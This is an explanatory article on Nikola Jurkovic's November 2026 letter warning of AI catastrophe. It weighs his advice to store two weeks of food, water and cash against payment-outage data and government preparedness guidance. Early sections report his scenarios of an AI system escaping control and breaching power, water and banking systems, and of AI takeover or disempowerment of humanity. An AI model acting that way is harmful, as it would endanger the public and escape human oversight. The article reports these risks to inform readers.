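# Nikola Jurkovic's November 2026 advice to keep two weeks of food and water, and some cash

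## The letter and what it advised

On 26 November 2026, Thanksgiving Day in the United States, the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic posted an open letter on X titled "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones". Jurkovic told family and friends that AI could cause a worldwide crisis as early as 2027, and that humanity could lose control of its future by the end of 2030 unless developers slowed down. Most of the letter was about those dangers and the international rules that might reduce them. Near the end, Jurkovic advised keeping about two weeks of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking stopped working.

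Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* calls it an "evaluations non-profit". An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, including whether it could do something dangerous.

Warnings from inside the industry were already familiar by Thanksgiving. In *The AI Tipping Point*, a September article for Time, Perrigo (2026) described growing alarm among researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to the subject. In November, METR published a report on the acceleration of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) counted the report among that week's three big stories in *AI #194*, an issue of a weekly newsletter. A week before the letter, in *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted another rise in cyber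 incidents, most of which came with assurances that no attack had taken place.

This account of the letter relies on press reports, which quote parts of it and paraphrase the rest. The fullest is Faisal's *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (2026), for the technology site Paktechstan. RT en Español's *La aterradora carta de un especialista de IA a su familia* (2026), from the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, includes several passages in translation. Akila News' *AI સુરક્ષા સંશોધકની સનસનાટીભરી ચેતવણી* paraphrases the letter in Gujarati. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), an agency report, confirms the letter's title and place of publication.

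### The dangers and the remedy

Jurkovic began by writing that this was the first Thanksgiving on which he was not sure of reaching the next one. Faisal paraphrases the line as doubt about whether the family would live to see it. The Spanish version uses *llegar* (to arrive or get there), which is a little looser and could also cover a year so bad that nobody celebrates. The looser sense fits better with Jurkovic's estimate for the end of 2027, elsewhere in the letter, because that estimate includes outcomes in which people survive.

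Jurkovic thinks AI systems could surpass the smartest humans as early as 2027. Each generation of systems could then do the research needed to build a more capable one, which people in the field call self-improvement. He argued that without strict global rules, this process could keep accelerating until humans were unable to control it.

He named three scenarios as the most dangerous. In one, an AI system gets out of control and breaches critical infrastructure, which Akila News lists as electricity, water, communications and banking. In another, people with bad intentions use AI to help them make biological weapons. In the third, political and business leaders hand too much decision-making power to machines, perhaps in haste or without understanding what they are giving up. The household advice most clearly applies to the infrastructure breach, which people would experience as an outage.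 A gradual handover of decisions might not interrupt any service in a way that a household could notice.

As evidence that the danger was near, Jurkovic pointed to incidents during 2026 in which AI systems were involved in hacking several companies. The damage so far had been mostly financial. He warned that 2027 could be worse and that mass casualties were possible, and wrote that the year could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID". None of the press accounts includes a separate probability for such an event. The phrase also doesn't specify the kind of disruption, which matters to anyone deciding what to store because a pandemic and a payment system failure leave a household short of different things.

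Jurkovic expected ordinary life to change even if catastrophe were avoided. He predicted that most of today's jobs could disappear within a decade and that a majority of the world's people could end up unemployed. Plans for education, careers and starting a family could be disrupted within one to five years. Akila News also attributes to him the claim that money and established forms of power could lose their present meaning by 2030. Even if that paraphrase is fair, it is compatible with his advice to keep some cash at home, because the two concern different periods. Cash is a stopgap for days or weeks when electronic payment fails, and Jurkovic did not offer it as a way to preserve savings through an economic transformation.

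Jurkovic's main remedy was strict international rules to slow the race between AI developers and give the world time to assess the risks. He asked readers to raise the matter with their political representatives. He also wanted more people working on AI safety, including engineers, economists and philosophers as well as computer scientists. RT en Español presents this as an appeal to specialists to devote their careers to the problem, while in Faisal's version Jurkovic asks readers to encourage such people. These measures were meant to make an AI disaster less likely. Stored food does not do that, and none of the reports suggests that Jurkovic thought it did.

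### The two probabilities

Jurkovic put numbers on two events, and they differ in more than their dates.

In his longer-range estimate, Jurkovic wrote that "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", the probability that humanity would be "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 was about "that of a coin toss". Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day. Disempowerment means that humanity loses control over its future without necessarily dying out, so the estimate covers more than extinction. The press accounts do not give separate probabilities for destruction and disempowerment.

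The condition does real work. An overall forecast would also need the chance that a slowdown happens and the risk that would remain if it did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a slowdown has a 40 per cent chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10 per cent. The overall risk is then

(0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.34,

or 34 per cent. Those inputs are invented, and someone who thought a slowdown very unlikely would stay close to 50. Still, a headline that gives the risk as 50 per cent without the condition turns an estimate about one course of events into a prediction about all of them.

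For the nearer date, the end of 2027, Jurkovic put the chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at 5 to 20 per cent. According to Faisal, the figure covers both a takeover by AI that humans can no longer control and severe disruption to daily life. Faisal attaches no condition about a slowdown to this range and does not say how much of it belongs to each outcome.

This makes the range a poor guide to whether a household will need its supplies. Stored food and water would help in a ten-day power cut in March 2027, but if life then returned to normal, the December holidays would go ahead and the power cut would not count towards the 5 to 20 per cent. An AI takeover would count, though two weeks of food would be little use against it. The chance of a disruption that supplies could ease might therefore be higher or lower than Jurkovic's range, and the reports contain no estimate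 of that chance from him.

Together, the two estimates place most of the long-range danger after 2027. If losing control to AI would also stop the holidays, then at most 20 of the roughly 50 percentage points of risk can fall by the end of that year, leaving at least 30 for 2028 to 2030. This arithmetic is loose, because in Jurkovic's third scenario, where leaders give power away, people could be disempowered and still celebrate much as before. But it helps explain why a letter about the fate of humanity advises keeping only two weeks of food and water. That advice concerns the coming year, and on his own figures the 2027 holidays will most probably go ahead.

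Jurkovic presented the numbers as personal assessments rather than established probabilities, and none of the reports attributes them to METR. Before the letter, he had acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers do. For comparison, Faisal cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a former Google vice-president, who has spoken of a 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Jurkovic's 50 per cent is higher partly because it also includes outcomes in which humanity survives without control, and assumes that nobody slows development. But his estimate covers a much shorter period, which makes it more pessimistic in that respect.

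Jurkovic's job gives him reason to know what current AI systems can do. But whether two weeks of supplies is a sensible amount depends on how long a bank or a water company would take to recover from a failure, and his knowledge of AI is less directly relevant to that.

### The wording of the advice

None of the reports quotes the household advice directly, so this account relies on paraphrase. In Faisal's paraphrase, families should keep "about two weeks' worth of food and water" at home, along with some cash in case online banking fails. Faisal does not specify how much cash.

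RT en Español divides the advice in the same way, listing two weeks of food and water and, separately, cash in case digital banking is interrupted. Akila News combines the items, telling readers to keep enough physical cash, food and water to last at least two weeks. That would be more demanding, because "at least" turns an approximate quantity into a minimum, and a household would have to work out two weeks of spending and keep all of it in cash.

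The first version is more likely to be right. Two accounts in different languages agree on it, and the Gujarati article is unreliable on another detail when checked against Faisal's. It turns the 5 to 20 per cent chance that people cannot celebrate the holidays into a forecast that 5 to 20 per cent of people may go without a holiday. Its writer could easily have made a similar mistake when shortening the advice.

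Faisal and RT en Español both say the cash is in case online banking fails, but neither gives a specific reason for the food and water. Akila News does, saying that an out-of-control AI system or a serious technical fault could halt banking, power grids and digital transactions, leaving people to rely on the groceries and money they already have at home. This fits the first of Jurkovic's scenarios, though the explanation may be the newspaper's own.

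The three accounts mention no medicines, batteries, fuel or means of cooking, and give no quantity of water per person. They also include no advice to leave cities or to prepare for months of isolation. The advice as reported specifies two weeks of food and water but no amount of cash, so a household following it would have to decide how much cash to keep.

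## The case for the advice: which disruptions two weeks of supplies would cover

Only the link between cash and online banking is clearly Jurkovic's own. The other links below between dangers and supplies are inferences, mainly from his warning about critical infrastructure. He may have had a pandemic partly in mind, since RT en Español puts his warning of an event worse than COVID directly after the household advice, but the outlet may have chosen that order.

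The best argument for the advice is that stored food, water and cash are equally useful whatever causes a disruption, so the argument doesn't depend on Jurkovic's forecasts. Power, communications, payments and water rely on one another, so a fault in one can stop several, and repairs take time. Until the repairs are done, a household lives on what it already has, because shops and cash machines are least reliable when everyone needs them.

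The causes of recent outages are often unclear. *When Tech Fails Your Bank* (Jackson, 2026) reported outages at Chase, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and Bank of America. Mowshowitz somewhat sarcastically relayed the official explanations for that month's wider run of incidents, which were that AI had overloaded a system or that a hurried security patch had crashed it. A customer who can't pay for groceries has the same problem whatever the cause.

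The table matches each kind of disruption to the three items in the letter.

| Disruption | Food | Water | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments failure | Reduces what the family must buy | Little use | Main help, for as long as the money lasts and shops stay open |
| Power cut | Main help, up to two weeks if the family can eat it cold or cook without mains power | Vital where pumps stop | Some help, at shops with backup power |
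| Water failure | Little use, unless shops close too | Main help, up to two weeks at a gallon a person a day | Buys bottled water while shops have it |
| Shipping or ordering failure | Main help, often for more than two weeks, because shops rarely run out of everything | Replaces bottled water | Little use against empty shelves |
| Pandemic | Main help, replacing about two weekly shopping trips | Little use while taps run | Little use |

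### Payments

A card payment normally needs a live connection to the customer's bank. According to Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025), in *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain’s payment systems*, the shop's payment provider usually sends a request to the bank that issued the card, which confirms who the customer is, checks the balance, looks for signs of fraud and approves the purchase. A failure at the bank, in the network or at the shop can stop the sale.

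If a bank goes offline, its customers may lose the use of their cards, app and cash machines at the same time. Tom Dechaene, who retired on 30 November after more than ten years overseeing Belgian banks, thinks this will happen somewhere in Europe sooner or later. He expects the outage to last "a few days, maybe longer", according to The Brussels Times' *Keep cash at home in case of cyberattacks*. Cash or an account at another bank would help. *Cash in your emergency kit*, from the Dutch central bank (DNB), suggests that household members with separate accounts could hold them at different banks.

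A communications failure is harder to get around because it can cut off every bank at once. *Offline payments*, from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, explains how some cards still work. The customer inserts the card and enters the PIN, and the chip itself approves the purchase up to a set amount. The terminal stores the payment and sends it on when the connection returns. Since 1 July 2026, an agreement between the Riksbank and payment companies has allowed Swedes to buy essentials such as food, medicine and fuel this way during disruptions of up to seven days.

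That would cover half of Jurkovic's two weeks, but only for people who have a physical card, remember its PIN, and have a bank that has turned on offline payments for the card. Elsewhere, cards may not work offline, and a family that pays by phone may have no way to pay at all.

Cash machines cannot work offline. In Spain, Cremades and colleagues found that most have a battery that lasts 10 to 20 minutes, long enough for a controlled shutdown, and fewer than 4 per cent have another source of power. In *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, González Constán (2026) recalls that some of the machines that still worked during the 2025 blackout ran out of banknotes. This is the practical reason for keeping cash at home.

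Customers can lose access to their banking apps even when the bank's systems are working. The major Spanish banks kept their apps running on backup power, but many customers could not connect. Payments through Bizum, a Spanish service for sending money by phone, fell by more than 75 per cent.

If electricity, telephone and internet all fail together, people can pay only with cash or with offline card payments at battery-powered terminals, according to *Prepare for major payment failure with good fallback options*, by the Dutch payments association Betaalvereniging. The association describes such a complete failure as rare. In *Centrální banky se bojí kyberútoků na platební systémy*, Chlup reports that more than 70 per cent of central banks regard a total 24-hour outage of the main payment systems as a critical or significant threat to financial stability. For a family with food at home, though,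 one day without payments is mostly an inconvenience.

Cash is also only useful if shops are open. When only electronic payments fail, shops still have power, stock and staff, so a family can keep buying supplies until its cash runs out. A power cut stops electronic payments and also closes many shops.

### Power

During a power cut, a closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days, according to the usual US food-safety rule. A family can therefore make its two weeks of supplies last a day or two longer by eating its fresh food first, then its frozen food. But an electric cooker stops working immediately, and dry rice and beans are little use without another way to boil water, so part of the store needs to be food that people can eat cold.

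A power cut can also interrupt water and phone service. Many tall buildings need electric pumps to lift water to the upper floors, and a house with its own well usually loses water as soon as its pump stops. Phone masts keep working only while their batteries or generators last, often a few hours. In many parts of Spain, connections returned two hours after the power did. Without a connection, a family can be unable to pay electronically even though no bank has failed.

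Some shops coped much better than others. Cremades and colleagues compared the day of the blackout with 7 April, a similar Monday three weeks earlier. Card purchases at small shops fell by more than 80 per cent at the worst moments, partly because many shops closed. Without electricity, they could not use their computers, invoicing tools or scales. Card terminals were less of a problem, since their batteries last about 24 hours in average use. Large shops more often had generators, and some served customers whom other shops had turned away. From noon to midnight, the value of card spending fell by 63 per cent at supermarkets but by only 35 per cent in a separate category of large retailers and food stores.

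These figures support keeping both food and cash. A family could have used any open shop that accepted cash, but they would have had to find one first. Food at home would have let them wait. However, the outage lasted less than a day in most places. In a ten-day power cut, more of the large shops might also have closed, because generators need refuelling.

The letter's short list leaves out electricity. Andreas Stuhlmüller, head of the AI research company Elicit, published a longer list in October. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) describes it. His list includes weeks of food and water, a few weeks' spending in cash, a battery, a generator, solar panels, a satellite internet terminal and a hand-crank radio. Most of that equipment costs far more than the food. The radio is cheap, and it may be the best single addition to Jurkovic's list, because a family that hears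 when power is likely to return can judge how fast to use its supplies.

### Water

Water companies treat water, pump it into tanks or towers on high ground, and let gravity push it through the pipes. If the pumps stop because of a power cut or an intruder in the control system, the taps keep running until the tanks drain. That may take anywhere from hours to a day or more, depending on the size of the tanks and how much water people use. Homes on high ground and on upper floors tend to lose pressure first.

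Low pressure can also let dirty water from the surrounding soil seep in through cracks in the pipes, so a water company may tell customers to boil their water even after the taps are running again. A fault in treatment can lead to the same instruction. Stored water is useful in both cases, particularly for a household that can't boil water because the power is out too.

People can go much longer without food than without water, which makes water the most valuable item in the worst cases. Authorities usually send tankers or bottled water, so the household store matters most in the first few days or when the water supply fails across too wide an area for them to reach everyone. The store allows each person a gallon a day, and one flush of a modern toilet uses more than that. It will last two weeks only if the family flushes with other water, such as rainwater or used bathwater.

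### Shipping and ordering

A supermarket with power, staff and working tills can still run out of food. The tills record each sale, software turns the sales into orders, a warehouse assembles the goods and a lorry brings them. If an attack stops the ordering software or the warehouse system, there may be food a few miles away that nobody can send to the right shop.

A common rule of thumb is that supermarkets hold about three days' worth of stock, but the amount varies widely by product. Bread and milk may sell out in a day or two, while flour and tinned food could last for weeks if customers bought at their normal pace. They would probably buy faster than that, and a rush can empty a well-stocked aisle in an afternoon. But shops rarely run out of everything, and staff can go back to ordering on paper and by telephone, so two weeks of food at home might last three or four weeks if the family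 adds whatever it can still buy.

Attackers can also destroy stock directly. According to Landymore, in the autumn of 2026 hackers broke into the refrigeration systems of hundreds of French grocery stores and raised temperatures to as much as 122°F (50°C), which spoiled food and started fires. The head of Intermarché, one of the chains, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. Landymore thinks it probably did because so many programmers use it, but that is weak evidence about a particular attack. Dry and tinned food is a sensible reserve against such attacks because it doesn't need refrigeration in the shop or at home.

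### A pandemic

In a serious epidemic, whether natural or started with the biological weapons Jurkovic fears, people would fall ill or have to isolate, and every trip to a crowded shop would carry some risk of infection. Two weeks of food would let a family skip about two weekly shopping trips, perhaps early on, when people know least about the disease.

In a pandemic, stored water and cash would matter less than food, because taps and card terminals would normally keep working, though sickness among engineers could slow repairs. Deliveries or a helpful neighbour could often make stored food unnecessary too. COVID disrupted daily life for years, so if the event Jurkovic fears in 2027 is a disease, two weeks of supplies would get a family through only the start of it.

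### Dangers that supplies barely touch

Household supplies make almost no difference against the largest dangers in the letter. After an AI takeover, they would run out in two weeks and leave the family where it would have been without them. Mass unemployment would leave shops full but people unable to afford the goods. Over years without a wage, two weeks of groceries would help a little, but savings and public support would help much more. Disempowerment might not interrupt any services.

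Jurkovic's modest advice is consistent with his fears. The right amount of food to store depends on how long outages are likely to last and how much harm they would do, and the probability of human extinction has little bearing on either. A person who raised their estimate of AI takeover from 5 to 50 per cent, but still expected most outages to last a few days, would have much more reason to campaign for a slowdown but no more reason to store food. A year's supply would help in a longer outage, but it would be hardly more useful than two weeks' worth in a takeover.

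The advice addresses the part of the danger that a family can do something about by itself. A household can't negotiate an international treaty, but with stored food, water and cash it can keep a week without working cards or taps from becoming an emergency. A family can accept this advice even if it thinks the letter's coin-toss estimate is far too pessimistic.

### Two weeks for four people

Suppose a family of four stores a US gallon of water per person per day and 2,000 kilocalories of food. Over 14 days it needs

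4 × 14 × 1 = 56 gallons of water

and

4 × 14 × 2,000 = 112,000 kilocalories.

The water is about 212 litres and weighs about 212 kg, so it takes up the most room and needs a strong floor or storage in several places. Dry staples such as rice, pasta, flour and beans provide about 3,600 kilocalories a kilogram. If they supplied all the energy, the family would need about 31 kg, or a little over half a kilogram per person per day. The figure of 2,000 kilocalories per person per day is an average. Small children generally need less, and a teenager or someone doing heavy work may need more.

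Thirty-one kilograms of dry staples would be a poor choice in a power cut and a monotonous diet at any time. The family could replace three days' worth with food it can eat cold. Two kilograms of peanut butter and three of crackers provide roughly 24,000 kilocalories, enough for four people for three days. That leaves about 24 kg of dry food for the other eleven days. A family that can't cook without mains power would need more cold food, which would be bulky because tinned food is mostly water.

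The supplies would cost the family about $200, depending on where they shop. The dry staples would cost about $73 at $3 a kilogram, the peanut butter and crackers $40 at $8 a kilogram, and the bottled water $70 at $1.25 a gallon. Salt, cooking oil and a tin opener would add $17. These figures assume US prices for cheap, plain food, and better meals could easily double the food bill. Filling clean containers from the tap would save most of the cost of the water.

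The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) shows one way to work out how much cash to keep. The bank converted estimates of what people spend on food to a weekly figure and added a small margin. It intends the resulting benchmark of SEK 1,000 per adult to cover a week of essential purchases.

A family with two weeks of food at home can use the same method but leave out most of the food. If it would still spend $60 a week on fresh food, $40 on fuel and $30 on medicines and other needs, it would need $260 for two weeks, or about $300 with a 15 per cent margin. If it had to buy all its food, at $250 a week, it would need about $740. By this estimate, $200 of stored food reduces the cash the family needs by about $440.

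Many Americans already hold this much cash, so this part of the advice may require nothing new of them. According to the Federal Reserve's *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, 45 per cent of consumers keep cash somewhere other than a pocket, purse or wallet, and the average amount is $364. Most other people carry some cash, but the average is $69, which a family of four could spend in one trip to the shop.

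DNB recommends keeping small notes and about 50 coins, because a shop that suddenly has only cash customers will soon run short of change. It also advises people to build up the cash reserve over several months. Dechaene endorses keeping cash at home and would hold slightly more than the Dutch guideline, though he admits that he rarely carries any.

### When the supplies are worth their price

Whether the stores are worth buying depends on their cost, on the chance that the family will need them, and on how much they would then be worth. If *C* is the cost and *V* is the value in an emergency, the family breaks even when the chance of need is

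*p* = *C* / *V*.

If supplies cost $200 and would be worth $4,000 in a disruption, buying them breaks even when the chance of needing them is 5 per cent. If they would be worth $20,000, the break-even chance is 1 per cent.

The hard part is choosing *V*, which measures how much better off the family is than it would have been without the stored supplies, given the help it would have had from neighbours and relief services. If cards fail for a week while shops still accept cash, stored food may save only some trouble, worth perhaps a few hundred dollars. If the taps are dry and no tanker comes, the family might pay almost anything for drinking water, so $20,000 may be too low.

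Jurkovic's 5 to 20 per cent, as Faisal reports it, combines AI takeover with badly disrupted daily life and leaves out any outage that ends before the 2027 holidays. It is therefore not the chance of needing supplies, which this formula requires. Using 10 per cent anyway would give supplies worth $4,000 in an emergency an expected value of $400, twice their cost.

Separating the cases can change the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of the 10 percentage points are takeover and 2 are upheaval in which shops stay full. Supplies are worth nothing in either. The other 2 points are a long failure of services, in which they are worth $4,000. Add a 5 per cent chance of a shorter outage earlier in the year, in which they are worth $1,000. The expected value is then

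(0.02 × $4,000) + (0.05 × $1,000) = $130.

That is less than the $200 cost, so the family should not buy the supplies, even though the example is consistent with Jurkovic's estimate. With other numbers, buying could just as easily be worthwhile. The result depends on how likely the outages are and how much harm they would do, and his range includes neither.

A similar estimate from Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, has the same limitation. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as seeing perhaps a 20 per cent chance that within a year AI will stop people from living normally. His estimate includes death, enslavement and "collateral damage". Supplies might help with some of the collateral damage, but he gave no separate figure for it.

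The family can lower the cost by storing food it normally eats, using the oldest first and replacing it on ordinary shopping trips, so that it is only buying its groceries early. If it throws away $20 of its $200 stock each year and gives up $8 in interest, the yearly cost is $28. If having the supplies when needed is worth $4,000, the family breaks even at a 0.7 per cent chance of needing them in a year. At $20,000, it breaks even at 0.14 per cent. The expected value of $130 in the invented example above would be more than four times the yearly cost.

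This works only if the family eats the food. A household that cooks 2 kg of rice and beans a week would finish 24 kg in about three months, but one that never cooks them will probably throw most of them out. The water takes up space that a small flat may not have. A poor family also still has to find $200 at the start. The cash costs the least to keep. At 4 per cent interest, keeping $300 at home costs $12 a year plus some risk of theft or fire, and the family still has the $300 if nothing goes wrong.

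## What governments tell households to keep

Most official advice is to keep three days to a week of food and water. Two weeks is longer, but the American Red Cross recommends it, and Germany did too before changing its recommendation to ten days. Civil protection agencies, which prepare for disasters, treat such supplies as an ordinary part of running a household.

### From three days to two weeks

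The British government launched a three-year campaign called Be Ready on 22 October 2026. Its checklist, *Be ready for emergencies*, recommends keeping three days of bottled water and of food that needs no refrigeration or cooking, along with coins and notes in case cards or cash machines fail. The government has published similar advice since May 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), and France, Ireland and the Netherlands also use the three-day figure. The European Commission likewise encourages citizens to keep enough for 72 hours, according to PoliticsHome's *Tories draw up plans for household emergency planning pamplet*.

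Sweden and Norway recommend that households keep about a week of supplies, according to McFall's 2026 Newsweek article *Map shows countries urging residents to stockpile food as France issues warning*.

Japan's new National Disaster Management Agency began work on 2 November 2026 by asking residents to store enough food, water and portable toilets for at least three days, or for a week if they could, as Cacaj (2026) reported in *Japan’s Government Urges Residents to Stock Up*. Joetsu City's bulletin *一人一人ができる備えを* (2026) defines a three-day supply for one person as nine litres of water, nine meals and 15 uses of a portable toilet. It also includes a chart, presumably of the city's own residents, in which 61.5 per cent had no emergency supplies and only 14 per cent had enough for three days.

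Germany's Federal Office of Civil Protection and Disaster Assistance (BBK) recommends the longest period of any government covered here. In its November 2025 brochure, *Planning ahead for crises and disasters*, BBK recommends supplies for ten days "if possible", though it calls even three days a big help. In 2016 the government planned to recommend ten days of food but only five of drinking water, according to DW's *Germany to urge citizens stockpile for disaster* (2016). Before that, German authorities had long urged households to store two weeks' worth, and BBK had an online checklist for 14 days, according to DW's *What emergency supplies do you need?*, from about the same time.

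The US government's advice is vaguer. *Build A Kit*, a page on the Department of Homeland Security's Ready.gov site, last updated in July 2025, recommends food and water for "several days" and lists cash among the optional extras. Even that is hard to reconcile with Vice President Vance's statement in November that Americans need not stock up. Wood (2026), in *Map shows all 33 countries urging citizens to stockpile food*, says that Ready.gov and FEMA, the federal emergency agency, recommend "ideally up to two weeks", but *Build A Kit* does not include that figure. It may come from a 2004 guide by FEMA and the Red Cross, which recommended a two-week supply.

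The American Red Cross checklist still has three days of food and water for an evacuation, when people must carry everything, and two weeks for staying at home. It also includes extra cash. Jurkovic's advice is close to a shortened version of this list, without the radio, torch, first-aid kit and seven days of medicines.

| Adviser | Period | Water per person per day | Water for four people | Cash |
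|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 days | 3 litres, for drinking only | 36 litres | Coins and notes, no sum |
| Japan | 3 days, ideally 7 | 3 litres (Joetsu City) | 36 to 84 litres | Not among the items requested |
| Germany | 10 days if possible | 2 litres, including cooking | 80 litres | Yes, no sum |
| US government | "Several days" | 1 gallon (3.8 litres), including washing | 15 litres for each day | Optional, no sum |
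| American Red Cross | 14 days at home | 1 gallon | 212 litres | "Extra cash", no sum |

The size of the store depends as much on the daily allowance as on the number of days. Two weeks of water for four people is 212 litres at the American rate but 112 litres at the German rate, which many more flats could hold. The German allowance covers drinking and cooking but not washing, so a family using it would need to wash sparingly or find other water.

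Storing water is still more urgent than storing food. BBK's *Stockpiling* estimates that a person can manage for three weeks without food if necessary, but only four days without liquid.

### Why three days, and why ten

These periods are mainly estimates of how long a household may wait for help, which can be much shorter than the recovery time. A broken water main may take two weeks to repair, but if tankers arrive on the third day, a family needs only enough water to last until then. According to DW, supplies under the German plan of 2016 were to last until the state could organise its response.

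Jurkovic's two-week supply could therefore be reasonable either because he expects help to take longer than governments assume or because he wants a margin of safety. The press accounts of the letter don't give his reason.

Agencies also want households to keep supplies so that more help is left for others. Dan Jarvis, the British security minister, said that prepared households reduce the pressure on emergency services, which can then give priority to people who need more support. BBK gives the same reason. Goshi Hosono, the head of Japan's new disaster agency, put more emphasis on the limits of government. He said at the agency's launch that central and local governments could do only so much in a massive disaster, according to *(Update) Japan New Disaster Agency Calls on Public to Prepare for Disasters* (2026), a report by the news agency Jiji Press.

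A simple example shows how much the speed of help matters. Suppose the taps fail in a town of 100,000 people. Tankers reach 20,000 more people each day and keep supplying everyone they have already reached, so the whole town has water by the fifth day. If nobody has stored any, those whom the tankers reach on the second day have gone one day without, those on the third day two days, and so on. The total shortage is

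20,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 200,000 person-days.

The table shows the shortage that remains if 60 per cent of people have stored water and the tankers go first to everyone else. It also shows the shortage if the tankers work at half the speed.

| Tankers reach everyone by | Nobody has stored water | 60% have three days' worth | 60% have two weeks' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
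| Day 10 | 450,000 | 270,000 | 60,000 |

Three days of stored water removes 80 per cent of the shortage when help is fast, and storing more adds little. When help is slow, three days' worth removes only 40 per cent, while two weeks' worth removes 87 per cent. In the two-week column, only people who had stored nothing still run short, and even they are better off because the tankers reach the last of them on day 4 instead of day 10.

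Three days of supplies is sensible for a storm, because crews and tankers can come from places the storm missed. An attack on water or power systems across a whole country would leave few unaffected places to send help, so it could take much longer to arrive. BBK's brochure warns that a single disruption can have several effects at once, and that help may take a while to reach everyone. That is a good argument for keeping supplies for ten days or two weeks, and it applies to the kind of infrastructure breach Jurkovic fears.

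Governments also have a practical reason to ask for less. Three days of supplies costs little, and the British campaign encourages people to start with what is already in their cupboards and add an item or two at a time. If a government asked for two weeks, some households might decide it was hopeless and store nothing. Judging by the Joetsu figures, most people do not manage even three days. A government may therefore choose a low figure because of what it thinks people will do, as well as how quickly it expects to reach them.

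None of this advice is compulsory. Jarvis said that "those who can follow this advice should follow this advice", and the British checklist says that some people will manage only a few of the steps. The moral duty to prepare falls mainly on people with the money and space to do so.

### Which threats the agencies name

BBK names the widest range of threats: extreme weather, cyberattacks, disinformation, sabotage and war. The British campaign's home page, *Are you emergency ready?*, mentions severe weather and cyberattacks. When ministers launched the campaign, Wes Streeting, the defence minister, also spoke of hostile states and terrorists disrupting supply chains, and asked how people would cope if the payment system at their local supermarket failed, according to *Don't panic* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf Times.

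Japan's reasons are mostly geological. Hosono was thinking of an earthquake in the Nankai Trough off the Pacific coast, another directly beneath Tokyo, or an eruption of Mount Fuji. The Japanese Cabinet Office's leaflet *みんなで減災* (2026) has chapters on earthquakes, tsunamis, storms and floods, volcanoes and snow. *Build A Kit* refers only to "an emergency".

None of these agencies lists AI as a threat in its household advice. The AFP report mentions AI only as background, noting that governments and companies shut down websites in the week of the British launch after AI uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that helps run about 70 per cent of the world's websites.

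Still, if an AI system broke into a water company, the company's customers would experience it as another cyberattack. Apart from the cause, the failures of water, shop orders and payments in BBK's brochure are very close to Jurkovic's infrastructure scenario.

The official advice therefore supports keeping the supplies much more than it supports Jurkovic's forecast, and a government checklist is not a sign that officials privately share his fears. Cacaj reports that some people in Japan suspected something similar when they heard the term "emergency request". Hosono described the request as part of everyday preparedness.

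### Where the "33 countries" came from

In early November, news sites reported that 33 countries were urging their citizens to stock up. One of the reports was Moran's (2026) *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply*, on the conservative American site PJ Media. The number comes from McFall's Newsweek article of 28 October, which lists 33 countries by continent without giving the total: 17 in Europe, six in Asia, four in South America, three in North America, two in Oceania and one in Africa. Two days later, Wood put the total in a headline for the entertainment and news site VT and credited the map to Newsweek.

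McFall's list covers countries where a public authority gives advice about emergency supplies, even if the advice is local, old or not specific about quantities. India's disaster agency recommends an emergency kit but doesn't say how long it should last. For Australia, McFall cites Western Australia's advice to cyclone-prone areas, and for South Africa, advice from the city of Cape Town. The German advice has existed in some form for more than a decade, and the American page dates from 2025.

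Wood presented the list as a sudden convergence, writing that it "grew again this week" and included every major economy on Earth. But the list leaves out China, the world's second-largest economy, as well as Italy and South Korea. Wood also acknowledged that each country had its own reasons, such as earthquakes in Japan and the Russian threat in the Baltic states, which weakens the idea that they were all reacting to the same thing.

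It would also be reasonable to count every country covered by the European Commission's 72-hour advice, which is for people in all 27 EU countries. Only 14 of those are on McFall's list, and adding the other 13 would bring the total to 46.

Some readers took the fact that 33 countries advised storing food as a sign of a coming world war. *Aclaran inquietante teoría por la que 33 países piden almacenar comida* (2026), from the Colombian news site Pulzo, responded that the aim was to prepare families for emergencies. The figure of 33 mostly shows how common such advice already was, although the British campaign and the Japanese request were new that autumn and may show that governments had become more worried about disruption.

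### Why central banks recommend cash

Civil protection agencies tend to recommend cash without naming a sum. The British checklist leaves it to each family to work out what it would need for essentials. Some central banks are more specific:

- The Riksbank's benchmark, as described above, is SEK 1,000 per adult for a week.
- The Dutch central bank, DNB, recommends €70 for each adult and €30 for each child, to cover three days.
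- Authorities in Austria and Finland suggest broadly similar amounts to the Dutch, up to about €100 per person, as the European Central Bank reported in 2025.

Central banks issue banknotes and help to keep payment systems running, so they are partly responsible for fixing a payments failure. Cash is the oldest fallback, but it works only if people have it before the failure starts. People who keep some notes at home also leave working cash machines free for others, just as people with stored water leave the water tankers for others.

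A central bank that wants cash to survive as a fallback also has a self-interested reason to encourage people to hold it, even if no attack is likely soon. As fewer people use cash, banks close machines and shops stop accepting notes, which makes it harder to maintain. This self-interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and the sums are small.

For two adults and two children, the Dutch amounts come to

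(2 × €70) + (2 × €30) = €200

for three days. At the same daily rate, two weeks would require about €930, or much less for a family with two weeks of food at home.

Jurkovic's advice to keep some cash is in line with the Swedish and Dutch central banks' recommendations, which cover a week at most. Akila News's less likely version of his advice, two weeks' worth of cash, would cover at least twice as long as either bank recommends.

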